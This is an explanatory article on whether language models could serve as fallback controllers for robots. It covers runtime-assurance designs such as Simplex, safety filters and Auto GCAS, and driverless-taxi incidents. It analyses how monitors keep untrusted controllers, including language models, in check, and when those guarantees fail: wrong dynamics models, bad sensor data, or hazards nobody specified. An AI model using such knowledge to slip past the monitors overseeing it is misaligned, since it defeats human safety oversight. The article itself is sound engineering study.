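# Language models as fallback controllers for robots in off-nominal situations

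## What does a robot do when it meets a case it was not built for?

Most robots that work without a driver or operator run on software that engineers designed and checked for a stated range of conditions. These robots include warehouse carts, delivery drones, driverless cars and underwater survey vehicles. The software that runs a robot in normal operation, called its nominal controller, is usually deterministic. It gives the same command for the same inputs, so test results tend to carry over to service. An off-nominal situation is a state of the robot or its surroundings outside the conditions the engineers checked. The fallback is what the robot does in that situation, when its normal operation can no longer be trusted.

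Engineers have traditionally kept fallbacks simple and fixed them in advance. In the past few years, several research groups have instead tried using a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. When the nominal controller has no suitable action, the robot's software sends the model a description of the situation, and the model selects or proposes the next step.

### Layered control and stated conditions

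A typical mobile robot divides its work among layers. Perception software uses camera images and other sensor readings to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it. A planner uses a map to compute a route, and a tracking controller computes the steering and speed commands that keep the robot on it.

The simulated warehouse robot in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) is a typical example. Its planner runs a shortest-path search over the map and treats the robot as a point, ignoring how it turns and brakes. Its tracking controller uses model predictive control (MPC). Five times a second, it plans a four-second trajectory that respects the robot's dynamics and avoids obstacles, then carries out only the first step. The controller may leave the route briefly and slightly to pass an obstacle. Around a large obstacle, the optimisation problem has several separate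 candidate solutions, and the solver can settle on a poor one or run out of time. A supervisory layer above the planner and controller handles their failures, and in most navigation software it consists of hand-written rules.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, sorts driving functions by time scale. Operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, work over milliseconds, while tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, work over seconds.

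The usual term for "stated conditions", also found in the same regulation, is operational design domain. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including limits on weather, place and time of day. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. A warehouse robot may have no such document, but it still has a domain, because its engineers assumed certain conditions, for instance that the map shows every large obstacle.

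### Four kinds of off-nominal situation

Some off-nominal situations begin with a fault in the robot. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026), which tests language models on diagnosing faults in underwater vehicles, starts from a real incident. A battery mass slid forward inside a long-range survey vehicle of the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute. The nose dropped more than 30 degrees below level, and the tail fin that controls pitch moved to the end of its travel and stayed there.

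The ordinary controller could not level the vehicle because the fin can produce only a limited force. A torpedo-shaped vehicle of this kind changes depth by tilting and driving forward along its own axis. If its centre of gravity moves forward by Δx and the fin does not correct for it, the vehicle settles at a nose-down angle of arctan(Δx/BG), where BG is the vertical distance between the centre of buoyancy and the centre of gravity. The fin can cancel a small shift, but its force grows roughly with the square of speed, so a shift it can cancel at one speed may be too large at a lower speed. When the shift is too large, the nose stays down and the propeller drives the vehicle deeper, even though the controller is already commanding the fin's maximum correction.

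In other cases the robot itself works but its perception fails. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It had been trained only on images from clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain began after twenty seconds, the estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway. The rain made the images out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data.

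A planner or controller can also fail to find a solution. In Ceder and colleagues' warehouse, this happens when an object blocks an aisle or pallets stand in a U shape, and the map does not show them. The tracking controller cannot find a large enough detour, so the robot stops. The controller alone did not finish correctly on any of 20 such test layouts. Fourteen runs reached the step limit, and a watchdog (a timer that ends a run when the solver keeps missing its deadlines) stopped the other six. None of the runs ended in a collision.

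In the last kind of situation, a robot may recognize familiar things but miss what they mean in context. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) gives the example of an electric aircraft about to land on a rooftop pad. Its vision system may locate the pad with high confidence, and its control software may be able to land there, even though the building is on fire. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) collects cases from real roads. Tesla's driver-assistance software disengaged behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The software had detected real traffic lights and real images of stop signs, but it lacked the context that made them irrelevant. Elhafsi and colleagues call such a case a semantic anomaly,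 an unusual combination of individually familiar things.

The truck also shows that "off-nominal" covers more than "outside the operational design domain". It can appear on a permitted road, in good weather, at a permitted hour, so a list of road types and lighting conditions would not exclude it.

The four kinds also show up differently in the robot's own data. A planner that finds no route returns an error, and a fin stuck at its limit shows in the telemetry. The network in the rain kept returning estimates, but they were wrong. The burning roof may produce no faulty signal at all, which makes it the hardest of the four to catch by checking components one at a time.

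### The usual responses

The simplest response is to stop. This often works well for a cart in an aisle, but a drone can't just switch off in the air, and a car may stop somewhere dangerous. When Elhafsi and colleagues recreated the truck and the billboards in a driving simulator, the car stopped in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

Another response is a scripted recovery. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes the default script in Nav2, a navigation package for mobile robots. When navigation fails, the software first clears its stored obstacle maps, in case they show obstacles that are no longer there. If the robot still cannot proceed, it makes a quarter turn on the spot, then waits five seconds, then backs up 15 centimetres, trying to navigate again after each step that succeeds. The cycle repeats up to a set number of retries. The order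 of the steps does not depend on why the robot is stuck.

The right response depends on the cause, though. The robot should wait if a pedestrian is in the aisle, find a new route if pallets block the way, and ask for help if the passage is sealed. Engineers can script these responses if they know the cases in advance. Ceder and colleagues wrote rules for the situations they had staged, with tests such as "stopped for at least four seconds", and the rules led to a correct outcome in 18 of the 20 frozen layouts. That is a high standard for a language model to beat, at least in cases an engineer has anticipated.

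If the robot cannot carry on, it can go to a safe state, where it can remain without unacceptable risk. For road vehicles, the European regulation calls this the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, and calls the manoeuvre that leads there a minimal risk manoeuvre. An underwater vehicle can drop a weight and float up. A drone can land, but Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out that a drone that simply descends when its vision fails may come down in trees or on a road.

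One remedy is to plan for a recovery set, a region of states that the robot can enter and then stay in. From any state in the region, and under any disturbance within the assumed bounds, the recovery controller must keep the robot inside the region at the next step. It may use only the measurements that still work after the failure. A drone standing on the ground at zero speed meets both conditions, since it needs no obstacle detector to avoid a collision in the air. However, the guarantee depends on the region being chosen well. Someone has to choose the landing field in advance, and a field that was safe at design time may have people in it when the drone needs to land.

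When none of this resolves the problem, the robot can call a human, as Waymo's driverless taxis do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. One agent for roughly 43 cars is enough only if the cars seldom need help.

Remote staff generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration, according to Senator Markey's office's *Remote assistance investigation report*, which followed a 2026 inquiry into seven American operators. They give guidance or approvals when the driving system cannot proceed or is unsure how to. In *Company responses to RAO letter*, from the same office, the truck developer Aurora gives an unusual road closure as an example. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a remote worker may propose a path, but the car's own software evaluates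 the proposal and stays in control. The car may still stop if stopping is safest, and in some cases roadside staff must retrieve it. European rules also forbid the remote operator to drive.

So there is already a precedent for a slow adviser outside the control loop whose suggestions the vehicle can reject. This arrangement depends on a radio link, which a vehicle under sea ice does not have. That is one reason Halba and colleagues consider a model that could run on board.

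### Stuck or in danger

How much any adviser can help depends on how long the robot can wait. A robot is stuck but safe if the time until harm occurs without a new instruction is comfortably longer than the time needed to get an answer and act on it; otherwise, it is in danger.

The blocked warehouse robot is safe standing still, so a late answer only delays it. *WayFinder* (2026), a navigation system for ground robots, checks for this case. The software takes the distance to the goal at the start of a recent stretch of travel and subtracts the shortest distance reached since. If the difference shows that progress has stalled, the low-level controller pauses, and a model on a remote computer receives the robot's maps and returns a new waypoint.

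The language model that Ceder and colleagues used took a median of 1.5 seconds to answer. A car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about 42 metres in that time. Ceder and colleagues' robot is much slower, but they still left their code's rule for imminent collisions switched off, because a pedestrian can close the gap within one to two seconds and the supervisor's decisions arrive too late. The MPC remained responsible for avoiding people. The models that Halba and colleagues ran on a single graphics card took far longer, between about 45 and 250 seconds per trial. In 250 seconds, a vehicle pitched 30 degrees down at their simulator's cruising speed of 1.13 metres a second would sink about 140 metres.

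In the 2024 paper with the burning building example, Sinha and colleagues observe that most earlier work on language models in robotics assumed the robot could safely wait for an answer. That is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but a late answer can make a crash unavoidable for a fast drone.

A robot can also move from one condition to the other. A car that pulls off the road is no longer in a dangerous situation, only an inconvenient one, and can then wait for advice. Halba and colleagues recommend the same order under water, where the conventional control software puts the vehicle into a safe state while the model generates a plan. This requires fast protection that does not depend on the model, such as the verified backup controller in the Simplex architecture. The change can also go the other way. A car stopped in a live lane is still in danger, and a hovering drone is safe only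 while its battery lasts.

### Language models, VLMs and VLAs

A language model is a general-purpose model that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and it can then respond to requests they did not specifically prepare it for. It generates its answer piece by piece, so a long chain of reasoning takes longer than a short verdict. In a robot, it may receive a written status report and return the name of a recovery action.

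A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gave a VLM a drone's camera view and a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the VLM returned the image coordinates of possible landing spots. Some were good, but others were near people or cars, or too tight to reach without a complex manoeuvre. These models have no built-in account of how a particular machine moves, so in most designs conventional software turns their output into motion and checks it.

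A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot motions. It can do much of the work of the planner and the tracking controller, but it leaves fewer points where other software can inspect a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

### The question

Sinha and colleagues (2024) consider it virtually impossible to foresee every rare case in a normal design process. Ganai and colleagues add that fixed fallback regions and human helpers will not suffice in open environments, where there are too many possible failures to list. The argument for using language models is that their broad general knowledge might let them recognise, for example, that a roof is burning even if no engineer wrote a rule about fire.

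Engineers trust the nominal controller because they stated the conditions it would face, designed for them and tested against them. A general model comes with no comparable statement for a given robot, and it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The fallback would also, by design, use the model where test data are thinnest. Giving the model authority in these cases therefore needs some other justification, which may depend on how much authority it gets. A justification for letting it choose among several checked manoeuvres may not extend to letting it write a new plan or move the robot directly.

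## How does runtime assurance keep an untrusted controller safe?

Engineers already have a method, runtime assurance, for using components they cannot verify. It monitors the running system and overrides an untrusted part when that part's commands would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), stresses that the method does not depend on where the commands come from. The source may be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human pilot. If that is right, it could also be a language model, and the method's guarantees might justify using one as a fallback controller.

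### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s as a way to make software upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) reports that factories kept outdated control software because a faulty update could halt production. Running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote did not solve this, because the old copies outvoted an upgraded minority, and a bug in an upgraded majority brought the system down. Simplex lets new software run while a different, trusted program stands by.

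Sha stated the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

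A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Simplex therefore checks only whether the trusted controller could still keep the robot safe after the robot carried out the command. If the controller might not be able to, Simplex rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command.

The architecture has four parts:

- The untrusted controller runs the robot in normal operation. It performs well, but it is too complex to verify fully.
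- The safety controller does much less. It may only brake, or level an aircraft's wings, and it is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor predicts whether the robot is about to reach a state that the safety controller cannot handle.
- The switch determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

The monitor needs a definition of "cannot handle", and checking that the system has not crashed is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues call a state "safe" only if a controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely from that state. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it is not safe because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

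The recoverable region is the set of states from which a given safety controller can bring the robot into the recovery set, where it can then stay. The recoverable region is usually much larger than the recovery set. For example, a cart's recovery set might be "standing still, clear of the wall". Its recoverable region also includes every moving state from which the brakes can stop it clear of the wall. A cart with weaker brakes has a smaller recoverable region.

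At each check, the monitor works out where the proposed command could take the robot by the next check. If the robot would still be in the recoverable region, the command goes through. If not, the safety controller takes over while the robot is still inside. A robot that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, because either the monitor has confirmed that the next step stays inside or the safety controller is keeping it there. The proof does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof.

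They do have to verify everything else. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults the designers have assumed.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight conditions that the older control laws can stabilise.

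### A cart and a wall

A cart heading straight for a wall at 2 m/s illustrates the switching rule. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The safety controller brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues use the same model, limits and interval to compare runtime assurance methods.

A vehicle that brakes at a rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use this formula to define the recoverable region of a ground rover. The cart needs 2 metres. However, a rule to switch at 2 metres would be too late, because the untrusted controller can do as it likes until the next check. At worst, it accelerates at the limit for the whole period:

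- distance covered before the next check: 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m
- speed at the next check: 2 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1 m/s
- distance needed to stop from that speed: 2.1² / (2 × 1) = 2.205 m

The total is 2.41 metres. If the wall is closer than that at a check, the safety controller has to take over immediately. At 2.4 metres, it can still stop the cart 0.4 metres from the wall, but not if the cart accelerates for one more period.

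The distance grows quickly if the checks are less frequent. With one check a second, the cart could travel 2.5 metres and reach 3 m/s before the next check, then need another 4.5 metres to stop, for a total of 7 metres.

The monitor can also be less cautious if it checks the actual command instead of assuming the worst one. If the command is to coast, the cart will travel 0.2 metres and then need 2 metres to stop, so 2.2 metres of clearance is enough. Phan and colleagues describe both approaches. Assuming the worst is simpler, but simulating the actual command interrupts the untrusted controller less often.

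Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s². Stopping from 2.1 m/s takes 4.41 metres, so the switch should come at 4.615 metres, but the monitor still switches at 2.41 metres. If it lets the cart continue at exactly that distance, the cart starts braking from 2.1 m/s with 2.205 metres left and hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The software works as specified and the mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is false for this floor because it depends on stronger braking than the cart now has.

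Designers can allow for wet floors by always setting the limit at 4.615 metres, but the monitor then interrupts the cart at almost twice the necessary distance on dry days. The wider limit also covers only the conditions the designers considered. If an oil spill cut the braking to 0.2 m/s², the limit would have to be about 11.2 metres.

### When neither controller is verified

The original Simplex design needs a safety controller that engineers have verified in advance. This is easy to build for the cart, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there may be no direct way to construct one for a machine with more complicated dynamics. Its Black-Box Simplex design checks each plan while the robot is running and always keeps one checked plan in reserve, so it doesn't need a controller verified in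 advance.

The cart's untrusted controller would propose to accelerate for one period. A second controller, also unverified, would extend this into a complete plan to accelerate for one period, brake for 21, and then stand still. A decision module would simulate the plan and accept it only if the cart stays within its limits at every step and can safely repeat the last command forever.

If the module accepts the plan, the cart carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. A tenth of a second later, the controllers produce a new plan. If the new plan fails the check or arrives late, the cart carries out the next command of the stored plan, which here is to start braking.

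Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, as long as the decision module is correct and the robot starts with a safe plan. A decision module could keep the cart safe by rejecting every plan, but the cart would then stay parked forever. They therefore also prove that the untrusted controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the second controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

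Another test of the design had 15 simulated F-16 aircraft, controlled by imperfect neural networks, cross a circle. Two collided when the networks flew them directly. With plan checking, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout.

The reserve plan could come from almost any source, including a language model, as long as the decision module can check it. But the module checks plans by simulation, so it needs an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and consider it acceptable because conventional control theory has it too. On the wet floor, their decision module would approve the same fatal plan as the ordinary monitor if its simulation assumed dry brakes.

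Some systems choose among several recoveries. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres.

### Giving control back

In the traditional design, the safety controller keeps control once it takes over. This is safe, but the robot may never finish its task. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to return control to the untrusted controller, in their case a neural network.

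Two rules have been proposed for returning control to the neural network. Under the first, the system simulates the network a number of steps ahead and returns control only if the network would not trigger another switch in that time. Under the second, the system waits until the robot is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Both rules are stricter than requiring only that the next command be recoverable, because under that weaker requirement control might switch back and forth between the two controllers.

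While the safety controller is in charge, the neural network keeps running in the background, and the system retrains it to avoid the mistake that caused the switch. Phan and colleagues compared two training methods on networks that balance an inverted pendulum. In one method, the safety controller replaced each dangerous command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own dangerous command. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, networks trained on the replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. Apparently, a network trained only on corrected commands does not learn which commands to avoid.

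Both rules for returning control depend on the same model of the robot as the original switch. They can show that the robot is back in a good position according to that model, but not that the model is still right. If a wet floor caused the trouble, the untrusted controller may regain control of the cart while the floor is still wet.

### Safety filters

Switching can change the command abruptly, such as from full acceleration to full braking in the cart example. Hobbs and colleagues note that such jumps can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. A safety filter instead searches at each step for the permitted command closest to the one the untrusted controller proposed.

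The most common way to define "permitted" is with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the cart, Hobbs and colleagues' function amounts to h = 2d − v², where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed towards it. It is zero when the cart has just enough room to stop.

Distance alone would not work as h. A command changes the cart's acceleration, which affects distance only through speed, so the condition below would contain no command for the filter to adjust.

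The method assumes that the robot's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Here u is the command, f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and g(x) describes the effect of the command. The filter permits a command if

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ∇h, the gradient of h, measures how h changes with each part of the state.

- ∇h·f(x) is the rate at which the safety margin h would change with no command. For the cart it is −2v, since coasting towards the wall uses up the margin.
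- ∇h·g(x)u is the effect of the command on the margin. For the cart, with acceleration a as the command, it is −2va. Speeding up uses the margin faster, and braking preserves it.
- α(h(x)) is the rate of loss that the filter tolerates. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when the cart is far from danger, but it may not shrink at all at the edge of the safe set.

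With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the condition for the cart becomes a ≤ h/(2v) − 1. At 2 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m | 8 | 1 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 4 m | 4 | 0 (coasting) |
| 3 m | 2 | −0.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter therefore starts limiting the cart much earlier than the switch did, but gently. The choice of α determines how early and how sharply it acts. With α(h) = 5h, the filter would not restrict the cart at this speed until it was 2.8 metres from the wall, and would then have to brake more sharply. These figures assume the filter adjusts the command continuously. A filter that updates ten times a second needs some extra margin, for the same reason as the switch.

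A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if the robot always has some command that satisfies the condition. On the dry floor, the cart always has one, because full braking makes the first two terms cancel and α(h) is never negative inside the safe set. On the wet floor, where the brakes are half as strong, the first two terms add up to −v under full braking, so no available command satisfies the condition at the edge of the safe set. A filter designed for the dry floor would still treat full braking as a solution, and the cart would run into the wall.

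Designers can handle uncertainty by adding a term for disturbances and requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. As with the switching distance, a larger bound makes the filter more restrictive. The guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds the bound.

### A system in service

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies these ideas to fighter aircraft, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

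The safety controller on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The monitor continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the safety controller begins the manoeuvre.

Starting a recovery too early was a serious concern. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They also gave pilots an off switch, and one pilot in a study of the system said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to use it. The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions.

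AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of these accidents. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will add it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

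These counts come from the system's developers and leave out any crashes the system did not prevent, so they don't give a failure rate. Still, the 2016 case is hard to dispute, because the pilot was unconscious.

Auto GCAS also has an easier problem than most off-nominal situations present, because the ground does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and pulling up is almost always the right response.

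### What the guarantees assume

All these designs, from the cart's switch to the F-16's pull-up, depend on three assumptions about the world, in addition to correct software.

Runtime assurance guarantees assume a correct model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Physical damage can cause such a deviation. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may not work after a physical failure, because its recoverable region was calculated for the undamaged machine.

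The RSimplex design adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, a more robust controller takes over, even if the machine still appears to be in a safe state. This covers damage such as increased friction in a cart wheel. But the designers must know in advance how large the discrepancy can get, and the method does not cover sensor or actuator failures. The underwater vehicle with the shifted battery might exceed those limits, since no controller could have got more force from its tail fin at that speed.

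They also assume correct knowledge of the robot's state. Phan and colleagues give both controllers access to the full state and note that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. In the cart example, a range sensor that reads 0.3 metres too long would let the cart continue when the wall is really 2.11 metres away. The cart would then hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s.

Designers can add checks on sensor data, such as whether each value falls within a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor more easily than plausible but wrong estimates, such as those from the camera network that steered the taxiing aircraft off the runway in the rain.

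Finally, the designs depend on someone having written down every relevant hazard. The cart's function h includes a distance to a wall and a speed, but no term for a hole in the floor. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL, so it would not account for a new mast missing from the database. In the extreme case of the burning rooftop, a filter with a perfect model of the aircraft and perfect measurements would still permit a smooth landing in the fire unless an engineer had included fire among the hazards.

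In an off-nominal situation, by definition, some assumption behind the normal controller has failed, but the safety guarantee may still hold. When pallets block the warehouse robot's aisle, the planner's assumption about the map is false, but the robot can still detect the pallets and stop. Runtime assurance keeps the robot safe but cannot get it unstuck. In the other three kinds of situation (a damaged vehicle, failed perception and a hazard of meaning), the safety mechanism itself may rely on the failed assumption.

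Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on fails, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot is still flying the aircraft when Auto GCAS is inactive. A driverless robot has no pilot to fall back on, so a language model would have to take the pilot's place.

### Simplex turned upside down

Using a language model as the fallback reverses the logic of Simplex. When something looks wrong in a Simplex system, control passes to the simplest and best-verified component available. The Boeing 777 falls back from its new control laws to those of the 747, and the cart falls back from its planner to its brakes. With a language-model fallback, a much larger model that engineers cannot verify takes over from the controller they designed and tested for the robot, and it does so when the situation is least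 familiar.

Sha's argument requires the component that takes over to have known properties. Nobody can prove comparable properties for a language model, so the argument does not support using one as the fallback. Black-Box Simplex allows an unverified fallback, but only because a verified module checks every plan first.

A designer can restore the usual arrangement by putting a conventional safety controller or filter between the language model and the motors. The model then becomes the untrusted controller, and the safety mechanism can reject its commands. Ceder and colleagues' warehouse robot works roughly this way, with the MPC continuing to avoid collisions while the language model selected a recovery. In a blocked aisle, where the robot's sensors and brakes still work, a bad suggestion from the model should therefore delay the robot but not cause a crash.

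Runtime assurance offers less protection when the model has to recognise a hazard that nobody specified in advance. If the model directs the aircraft away from the burning roof to another one, the filter can still check that the aircraft can get there without a collision, but not whether the second roof is a sensible place to land. After physical damage, even the collision check may be wrong, because the filter may be using the dynamics of an undamaged aircraft.

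## Why give such cases to a language model?

Proponents of using a language model have to show that it would do better than the fallbacks robots already have, such as stopping, following a script or calling a person. It is not enough to show that a conventional safety layer can limit the damage the model does.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, argue for using language models in such cases on autonomous vessels. In their system, Semantic Lookout, conventional software marks several short paths over open water on a camera image. A vision-language model then picks one of the paths or has the vessel hold its position, and an operator on shore can take over with a joystick at any time.

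Draft rules of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, require a vessel that leaves its operational design domain to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator. The operator needs time to understand the situation, and the vessel has to do something sensible until then. What counts as sensible may depend on what the scene means. For instance, a diver's flag means there are people in the water.

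Sinha and colleagues and Ganai and colleagues also claim that, for robots in general, no fixed response is safe everywhere and engineers cannot list every rare case in advance. Incidents with driverless taxis and experiments on human takeover give some evidence of how far these claims hold.

### When stopping causes trouble

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped abruptly before intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Video at a city hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck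 behind the cars.

Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but many stopped cars can block an emergency route. An engineer who considers the fallback one car at a time would miss that risk.

The cars did have a suitable rule, since Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, Waymo said a spike in these requests had created a backlog and delayed the answers.

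A small change in how often cars request help can greatly change how long they wait for it. Suppose one remote worker covers 43 cars, the ratio in Waymo's February 2026 figures, and spends 30 seconds on each request. Each car reaches a dark signal every two minutes. If the cars request help at one signal in ten, the worker can nearly keep up, and only a few cars are waiting at any time. If they request it at one signal in five, the queue grows until about 23 of the 43 cars are stopped, each waiting more than 11 minutes for an answer.

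A language model on board could in principle answer its own car's question, so there would be no shared queue. However, the cars met the same situation thousands of times in one day, which makes it a good candidate for a better rule. Waymo responded by improving its driving software for power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

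The power cut is therefore evidence that stopping is unsafe in some places, but it is weaker evidence that the alternative has to be a language model.

### Failures in cases already on the list

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is a poor example of a situation engineers could not foresee. Closed lanes are an obvious thing to plan for, and Waymo had already tried to fix the problem several times.

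InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's first recall notice about its cars entering construction zones. In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working. According to the notice, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

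Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV's spokesman called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the construction zone incidents.

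Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls Waymo filed that day covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

This record supports the narrower claim that engineers can name "closed lane" as a category but cannot list every arrangement of cones, signs and trucks that closes a lane, or everything else nearby that may compete for priority. Stopped school buses are a similar case, even though the legal rule is clear. According to Claims Journal, federal regulators are investigating Waymo cars that passed them, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

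Much of Waymo's driving software consists of learned models, so these failures do not show that hand-written rules are inadequate. They count against the idea that adding a VLM is enough. Waymo already uses one for unusual scenes, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision site. The other recall of 19 November concerned intersections where officers or emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

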